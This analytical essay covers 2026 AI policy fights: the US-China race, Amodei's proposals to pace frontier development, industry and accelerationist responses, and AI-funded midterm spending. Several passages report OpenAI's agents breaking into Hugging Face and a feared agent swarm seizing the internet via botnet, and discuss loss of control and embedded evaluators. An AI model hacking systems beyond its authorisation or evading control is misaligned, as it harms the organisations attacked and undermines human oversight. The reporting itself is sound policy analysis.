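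The intelligence explosion is also an awkward argument for an accelerationist. Five years of progress in six months would leave safety researchers very little time to check each new system. If they failed, the leading country would have built something it couldn't control, and it would not have gained a real victory over China. So the more decisive the race is, the more reason there is to be careful near the end. Anyone who dismisses loss of control as science fiction should also doubt that the race will be won so suddenly.

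How much a rule would slow American companies depends on how far ahead they are. Their lead in chips looks large. The most advanced chip China can buy with a license is Nvidia's H200, a tier below the company's best. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own.

Despite the American lead in chips, the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, partly because Chinese developers use their chips efficiently. Anthropic and OpenAI also accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models. Klare reports that Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, thinks China may be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope.

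If the American lead is six months, a 30-day review before each release would cut the lead in released products to five months, and a 90-day review would cut it to three. The loss would not grow with each new model, because developers can train the next one while officials test the last. The reviews would also not shrink the lead in research, which matters most in an intelligence explosion. A shortage of testers could make the delays longer. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors new technology, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have to test about six models at once under a 90-day review, compared with two under a 30-day review.

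If American developers stopped all frontier research for a year while Chinese developers continued, they would probably lose a six-month lead. The argument from competition is therefore strong against a long pause by America alone, but weak against testing, audits or incident reports. Some rules, such as security standards that make models harder to steal, would even protect the lead. The administration apparently didn't think a short delay would be disastrous, since it took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks.

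Chip sales probably affect America's lead over China more than a month of testing does. Sacks wanted looser controls on chips for China, and the administration eventually allowed sales of the H200. His side argues that Chinese companies that depend on American chips have less reason to build their own. That may be true, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s and are building their own chips anyway. Selling China the hardware it most lacks makes it hard to insist that 90 days of voluntary testing would endanger the lead.

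The claim that China will never accept limits looks weaker than it did a few years ago. Chinese companies already must submit many public chatbots for a government security assessment, though officials care a great deal about political content. China also signed the Bletchley declaration on catastrophic risk in 2023. Its two agreements with Trump in autumn 2026, on the incident channel and on military decisions, were modest, but they show that Beijing will negotiate about AI with its main rival. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised further cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, even though Washington had just tightened its chip controls.

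None of this commits China to a treaty. Beijing can change or ignore its domestic rules, and a promise to cooperate is easy to make. A country that is behind also has mixed motives. It benefits if a limit stops the leader from pulling away, but a limit that froze both countries where they are would keep it permanently behind, so it might agree and then cheat. Any serious agreement would require data center inspections, which Beijing has not publicly offered.

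Washington has not offered them either. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes Chinese state media. Trump rejected international regulation in his speech at the same summit. That China would refuse limits is therefore still a prediction, which the United States could test by proposing mutual inspections.

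## Why did AI companies call for a slower pace in 2026, and how did accelerationists answer?

Some demands for a limit came from the companies that accelerationists wanted to protect from regulation. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him that weekend. Accelerationists answered that nothing was stopping these companies from slowing down, and that the companies' real aim was to use rules to keep rivals out.

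### What led to the call

The companies called for a slower pace mainly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better successor without human guidance. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of models.

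In September, outsiders largely had to take the companies' word for this. Better evidence came on November 5 from METR, the group that studied Anthropic from the inside. METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster.

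On July 28, before Amodei's essay, more than 1,100 of the companies' employees published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), arguing that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

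The open letter's signers wanted the ability to slow down later, a smaller request than slowing down now. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this choice because people could sign even if they disagreed about how urgent the danger was. But it also means the signatures don't show how many employees wanted a slowdown in 2026. OpenAI's response was just as conditional, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future," according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

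Two events that summer made the need for a slower pace seem more immediate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and over the following weeks investigators revealed that the incident was much worse than it had first appeared. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

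A few days before the essay, the scientist Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports his warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control." Another employee, Jon Benton, had recently left and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety." Coxon's post reached people who don't normally follow AI research, including fans of the singer Sheryl Crow, who shared it. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun said that public anger about data centers had merged with researchers' fears about rogue agents. This surprised her because much of the left had long seen safety researchers as part of the Silicon Valley it distrusted.

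### Amodei's three steps

In 2023, Amodei saw little point in slowing AI. Models could barely act on their own, so using them to study how an AI agent might deceive people would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he argued, researchers had models worth studying and needed time to study them. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

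His first step was for every frontier company to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic promised to take this step whatever its rivals did. The later steps depend on it, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

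The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei thought regulation would work best because it would also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to start with voluntary standards, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

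Antitrust law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors from conspiring to restrict trade, and a court could treat an agreement to improve products more slowly as such a conspiracy. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds that existing protections for joint research only partly cover these agreements. Amodei therefore asked for a government waiver.

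The third step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited the superpowers' missiles. The column objects that satellites can count missiles but can't show whether the AI in a data center is training its successor or answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building might be able to tell, but China would have to let them in.

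Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the chips China can buy, so he was asking Beijing to cooperate while trying to hold it back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony."

On November 30, Amodei published a second essay outlining a law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and a rule for pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

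Suppose a company normally needs 12 weeks to build each model with the help of the last. A 60-day wait would stretch that cycle to about 21 weeks, and a 90-day wait to about 25, if work on the next model stopped completely in the meantime. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model, so the rule would slow AI's contribution to research without stopping the research.

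The pacing rule would block companies from training or deploying a model that passed certain levels of capability unless its safety had improved to match. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, said on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to set a speed for it. The rule partly avoids this problem because a regulator would only need to test whether a model can do particular dangerous things. But Amodei proposed no levels and left an agency to choose them. Depending on the agency's choice, the rule could stop almost every new model or almost none.

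### What the other executives endorsed

Altman came closest to endorsing the whole plan. He agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. The Indian Express reports that the next day he welcomed federal safety rules but said companies could start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He did not name a rate of progress that OpenAI would accept. OpenAI had already paused training on GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold.

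Musk wrote "Dario is right" and shared a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Such reviews would find some flaws in finished products, but they would not limit how fast anyone builds them, and they would reveal less about what happens during training than Amodei's evaluators would.

Hassabis said the essay pointed toward "the right path forward" but the details needed work. He linked it to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would test frontier models before release and work with federal agencies on national security. His statement did not commit Google to any of the three steps in Amodei's plan.

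Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, was the closest of the four to the accelerationists. He endorsed independent auditors and efforts to make the proposals "more than just talk," but he did not call for slower progress. In the same post he wrote that "we also need to accelerate and spread the benefits of AI," that both closed and open-source models should thrive, and that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

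### The accelerationists' replies

David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." He said that if they demanded their preferred regulations first, it would look like blackmail. The New York Times reporters Huang and Isaac wrote in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, agreed that developers were free to slow down but said their competitors wouldn't.

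Sacks was right that a company that believes its next model could be catastrophic shouldn't need a law to stop building it. But as Cornyn's second point implies, such a company might still want a law because its competitors could build the dangerous model anyway. The companies would also risk an antitrust case if they agreed with one another to stop, as Sacks suggested. His reply works better against companies that do nothing while they wait for a law.

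Others attacked the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name" because the leading companies wanted competition rules relaxed for them. The investor Bill Gurley said that if the government regulated AI, the companies must not write the rules or know the regulators. A few days before the essay, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had accused AI companies of talking up security problems to create demand for security products they planned to sell.

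These critics also had financial interests. Cohere competes with Anthropic, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed down. Nvidia had also just agreed to buy Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, for $12.9 billion. Neither side's financial interests are evidence of whether the danger is real.

Trump denied the danger more directly. In Ireland on September 13, he complained that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen." The next day he called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Altman replied to this resistance by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

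In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it shields them from competition, which more or less answers Trump's question. His argument is a reason to suspect the companies' motives, but it doesn't make the danger a hoax. Companies that make fire sprinklers, for example, profit from building codes that address a real danger.

Trump's own White House soon treated one of the dangers as real. The accord he unveiled on September 29 asks companies for controls to keep their AI systems from unintentionally hacking anyone. It also asks for an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's Greg Brockman signed, while Nadella attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only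 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord adopts a weaker version of Amodei's first step, and none of its four layers limits speed. Accelerationists could comfortably accept its terms, which Basu (2026) summarizes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What the companies did next

Anthropic largely kept its promise about evaluators, with important limits. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They did not get access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the hidden information, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level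 Access In AI Safety Push*.

Other evaluators got much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are doing something useful but have not provided the full access they promised.

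In a November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to add more than 100 others. If a model advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it to improve later ones.

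Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the original date or decide when the work is good enough to resume. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing papers, where a false statement could have legal consequences. This makes the delay believable, but it doesn't support the claim that safety was the only reason for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. But it held back the general release of some newer models, which led to "costly delays," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

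The delay is small compared with the speedup that METR found. At twice its earlier speed, Anthropic makes 24 months' worth of progress in a year, or about 21 months' worth if all its research stops for six weeks. Only some of its work slowed, so the company is probably still moving much faster than it was in 2025.

The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the stock was joining a major set of indexes that day, so some funds had to buy it regardless of the essay. The rise doesn't prove that restraint is profitable, although it is hard to argue that investors saw the six-week delay as a disaster.

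### Is this regulatory capture?

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes the case at length. It argues that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle," because only rich, established companies can afford to comply. If Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture, one would expect it to favor rules that cost its rivals more than itself, avoid expensive restraint until its rivals share the cost, and try to influence whoever enforces the rules.

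The rules Anthropic has supported mostly don't fit the first prediction. SB 53 burdens companies like Anthropic most, and Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies below the frontier. Lawfare noted that even before proposing it, he had repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies. The exemptions are in the law as well as in his speeches, which matters because a lobbyist might say the same things.

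The argument is stronger for companies that are about to reach the frontier. Suppose audits and safety reports cost $20 million a year. Over three years, that $60 million would be 6 percent of the budget of a company spending $1 billion on AI, the level at which the FRONTIER Act's audit duty would start, but only 0.6 percent for one spending $10 billion. This is a real advantage for incumbents, but it seems unlikely to decide who can compete, because a newcomer that can raise $1 billion for chips and staff can probably raise $60 million more.

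A speed limit would also be a strange tool for a cartel. Cartels usually restrict supply to raise prices, but a limit on the most capable models would give trailing companies time to catch up, making the leaders' products less valuable. The measures that most clearly help Anthropic's business are the ones Amodei wants to use against China. He would restrict chip exports and stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Both would hurt the Chinese companies whose cheap, downloadable models compete with Claude. These measures may also be good security policy, but they deserve more suspicion than a rule that binds Anthropic itself.

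The evidence on restraint slightly favors Anthropic. It held Mythos back from general release for months, and Amodei said in October that the company had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. It also lost Pentagon business by refusing to allow certain uses of Claude. Anthropic took these losses before any law forced its rivals to do the same. A cynic can answer that a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Amodei agrees, and says he tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice won them over. But if caution is profitable, that is a reason to expect more of it, and it doesn't show that the company wants to exclude anyone.

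The charge of regulatory capture is strongest on enforcement. Anthropic chose its own evaluators and negotiated what they could publish. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reports that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, which owns another evaluator, $1 billion over five years. METR did report that Anthropic was speeding up, which was unhelpful to a company calling for a slowdown two weeks before its listing. But an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access has a reason to be gentle. Gurley's condition that regulators should be people the companies don't know is a good one, and a government could come close to meeting it by picking and paying the evaluators.

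### Lobbying for weaker rules

Companies can also capture regulation by making it too weak to inconvenience them, and their lobbying record fits this better than a plot to crush startups. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI then opposed SB 1047. Anthropic was more supportive, but only after asking Scott Wiener to remove the state's power to act before a disaster happened.

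The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress in autumn 2026 revived this suspicion. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. It would not require evaluators to have a license, and it would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. It was also weaker than Amodei's own June proposal, which would have let the government block any model that failed its safety tests.

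Anthropic replied that the clause overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Six weeks later, Amodei called for much stricter rules. Under his proposal, government agencies or licensed organizations would test models, and regulators could block a model's training, internal use, or release. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and companies that complied with it could still be sued.

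A draft a company privately gives to lawmakers is usually better evidence of what it wants than an essay for the public. A more generous explanation is that Anthropic wrote the draft for a Republican Congress that would never have passed Amodei's full program. By the time he published the essay, Democrats had won both houses. The bill Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be a better test, especially if it has to choose between a strict bill and a weak one that could both pass.

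### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company." The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Its organizers also cite Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, including Max Tegmark, Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

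People who agree on so little could sign because the accusation is hypocrisy. Someone who believes the warnings can conclude that Anthropic should stop, while someone who considers them marketing can conclude that everyone should ignore them. Both suspect, as Sacks does, that the company's talk of safety serves its business. They would draw opposite conclusions about the law, since the safety advocates want rules that Anthropic can't write or escape, and most accelerationists want hardly any rules.

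Anthropic has defended its February decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead. This is consistent with asking for a law that binds everyone. But until such a law exists, outsiders have only the company's judgment to rely on, which the earlier promise was supposed to prevent.

Amodei responds to the broader accusation in his November essay. He says Anthropic's strategy is to show that careful development is possible, so that staff and customers push other companies to copy it. He says this has worked, although Anthropic has made many mistakes. He admits that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

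That promise depends on the company recognizing the danger in time, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would. He adds that companies can meet a legal duty to assess risks without taking it seriously, noting that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it actually uses.

Safety researchers also think Amodei asks for too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a slowdown by American companies alone couldn't last long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

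Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. That objection would disappear if China paused too. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause, or whether he thinks the benefits of AI are reason enough to keep going.

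## Did money or public opinion decide the conflict in the 2026 elections?

Neither money nor public opinion decided the conflict alone. Two rival networks, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, spent heavily on the midterms of November 3, 2026. Most of the candidates they supported won, but usually in safe seats. Voters distrusted AI, but they cared more about prices and corruption. Their distrust still limited what the networks could achieve with their money.

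### Two networks and a model from crypto

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) used Federal Election Commission filings to trace $125 million of the group's funding to OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's two founders. The Brockmans gave $25 million of this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

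Leading the Future is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It passes most of its money to other super PACs. Shortly before the election, it had paid out roughly $52 million, including $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans. The same donors could therefore pay for opposite messages. In ads that didn't mention AI, Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA," Trump's movement, while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior."

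The cryptocurrency industry had invented this model for the 2024 elections with a super PAC called Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favor regulation, and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Fairshake claimed credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. One such defeat can frighten many other politicians, so much of the benefit comes from races where the group spends nothing. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two chief strategists, used to be Fairshake's spokesman (HR NEWS, 2026).

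Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It wants transparency rules for frontier developers and tighter limits on chip exports, and it opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. It also has a super PAC for each party, but a nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies most of the money and doesn't have to name its donors. The nonprofit said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July.

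Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its gifts to Public First may be used to influence any candidate's election, so the common description of Public First as Anthropic's super PAC is not quite right. The company disclosed this restriction on the first gift only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. By then, many news reports had assumed that the money would pay for campaign ads, and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own, which the restriction doesn't cover.

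Anthropic's gifts could still help Public First's election work indirectly. Nonprofits of this kind usually have to keep election work below half of their spending. If other donors gave $60 million, the nonprofit could spend just under $30 million on elections. Adding Anthropic's $40 million would raise the limit to just under $50 million, even if all of Anthropic's money went to educating the public. Public education can also resemble campaigning. One Public First ad told voters that New Jersey "needs leaders like" Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked them to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as election work because it didn't tell anyone how to vote.

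Both networks promote AI but disagree about how to regulate it. The Nation (2026) complains from the left that both have opposed candidates who promised to take on the AI lobby. In North Carolina, for example, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, launched in June to oppose the industry more directly.

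### Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former Palantir employee, had written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan that Representative Jerry Nadler was giving up.

The attack ads focused on immigration, criticizing Bores over Palantir's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that carries out deportations, according to Winsome Marketing. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale donated to the network that paid for the ads. Public First replied with ads blaming "right-wing billionaires" for trying to buy the seat. Both sides avoided the dispute over AI law that had brought them into the race. Leading the Future had a reason to avoid it, since telling Manhattan Democrats that Bores had regulated AI companies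 would probably have won him votes.

The network spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of what Public First spent to support him range from $13.2 million, based on federal filings, to about $15 million. On June 23, Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, 39.1 percent to 35 percent, with 85 percent of the vote counted.

Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future, but a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million on Lasher, who also had the support of Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul. In total, outside groups spent about $18 million to defeat Bores or elect Lasher, somewhat more than Public First spent on Bores. The margin was four points, so any of these factors could have been decisive. The attacks may even have helped Bores by letting him run as the industry's enemy, as many observers suggested at the time.

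The result did little to weaken support for AI regulation in Congress. Leading the Future had replaced the author of the RAISE Act with Lasher, who had co-sponsored it (WYSU, 2026) and also campaigned on AI safety. The group could still have gained if other politicians concluded that writing such laws was politically dangerous.

In *Failing the Future*, Leicht had explained in April why this threat might not work. It frightens politicians only if they believe the money caused the defeat, and in this race there was always going to be another explanation. The attacks also brought Bores donations and publicity, so a moderate might decide that fighting the accelerationists was worthwhile. Fairshake had not faced a wealthy opponent willing to match its spending.

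Later events mostly support Leicht. Public First Action raised $20 million in about ten days around the primary. Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" for his network but a "strategic victory" for the AI safety movement, according to Encode. As the group's leader, Carson had reason to present the loss favorably, but Leading the Future's donors also became less willing to give. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit.

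### The November results

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and much less afterward. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes the drop to the public's growing hostility to AI. Leading the Future says it focused on primaries because ads do more there to make a candidate known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. That makes sense in safe districts, where the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress. But the network ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent, which is harder to explain if it thought its money was winning votes.

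Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published that count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written state AI laws.

Leading the Future spent more on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than on any other candidate in a competitive race. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, while NDTV Profit puts the sum at a little over $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Graham lost with 46.5 percent of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. American Mission also spent more than $500,000 on each of two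 House candidates, one in Montana and one in North Carolina, and both lost.

Estimates of the total also differ. Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, which adds up to at least $117 million. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted only $79 million from AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate races. The larger total probably includes issue ads and state campaigns, which a count of super PAC spending on congressional races would leave out.

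### Why win rates say little about influence

Leading the Future won about 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but a group can raise its win rate by choosing easy races. A super PAC that supported 40 candidates in safe seats and eight in close ones could lose all eight close races and still report an 83 percent win rate.

Fairshake's spokesman similarly claimed success in about 92 percent of its 2026 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns. The crypto industry had claimed Sherrod Brown's 2024 defeat as a victory. It spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate in 2026, but he won.

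Researchers could test whether money won votes by comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't, such as Republicans in districts that Trump had won by the same margin. They would also have to account for the groups' habit of backing likely winners. One Montana Republican lost his primary by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 backing his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times "I got crushed," but ads alone rarely move that many votes.

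Winning elections also doesn't guarantee Leading the Future the laws it wants, because some of the politicians it helped don't share its aims. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat in the anti-MAGA ad, was one of its top beneficiaries and wants "federal guardrails." A better measure of its influence than election results would be whether the politicians it helped sponsor weaker AI bills, or vote differently on AI, than colleagues it didn't help.

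Fear is the hardest effect to measure because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to write. Bores's defeat didn't deter every legislator. By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The same month, a bipartisan group of House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

Leading the Future may still get good value from its allies in Congress. Its donors mostly want to prevent laws, which is easier than passing them. A few allies on the relevant committee can delay or weaken a bill, and most voters will never hear about it.

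### How much voters cared about AI

Pollsters asked about AI in several ways, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports results from NBC's exit poll. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) covers the AP Voter Poll of about 100,000 voters. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports a pre-election survey of registered voters.

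| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC | AI and data centers as a factor in the vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |
| AP | AI as a factor in the vote | About 25% crucial |
| AP | Cost of living as a factor in the vote | About 90% crucial or major |
| Pew | Importance of AI to the vote | 44% very important |
| Pew | Importance of the economy to the vote | 84% very important |
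| AP | AI's effect on society | About 60% say more harm |
| NBC | A new data center in the voter's community | 76% opposed |
| Pew | Political leaders who support data centers nearby | 61% dislike, 8% like |

NBC asked about AI and data centers together, so its total of 56 percent includes people who were worried only about a data center being built nearby. Voters could also call as many issues crucial as they liked. Democrats and journalists still often cited the total as proof that AI had become a major issue. In Pew's list of 16 issues, AI came eleventh, just behind gun policy. Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54 percent called it very important, compared with 34 percent of supporters of Republicans.

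The distrust is real but was probably not the main reason Republicans lost. Consumer prices had risen 3.7 percent in a year, and about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse. More than half called government corruption crucial to their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The president's party also usually loses seats in midterms.

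Some evidence suggests that Republicans lost votes over data centers. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers report that their August survey of 1,000 adults found opponents of local data centers more likely to support Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have turned against data centers because Democrats were attacking them.

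Republican strategists were worried, though. In a memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around" the neck of Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Governor Greg Abbott promoted Texas as the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, then announced a halt to new data center permits as the election approached. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who called his halt a pause "in name only."

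### Slower AI or lower electricity bills?

Voters' views were clearest where data centers were on the ballot. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 local measures to restrict them, and 40 passed, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The one that failed was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and 11 of its municipalities passed outright bans. In Alhambra, California, 82 percent of voters approved a ban. Other trackers give slightly different totals because they count different kinds of measures.

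The record of 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because people organize ballot measures where many of their neighbors are already angry. National surveys avoid this problem and still find large majorities opposed. In the August survey, 65 percent of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, including 52 percent of Republicans.

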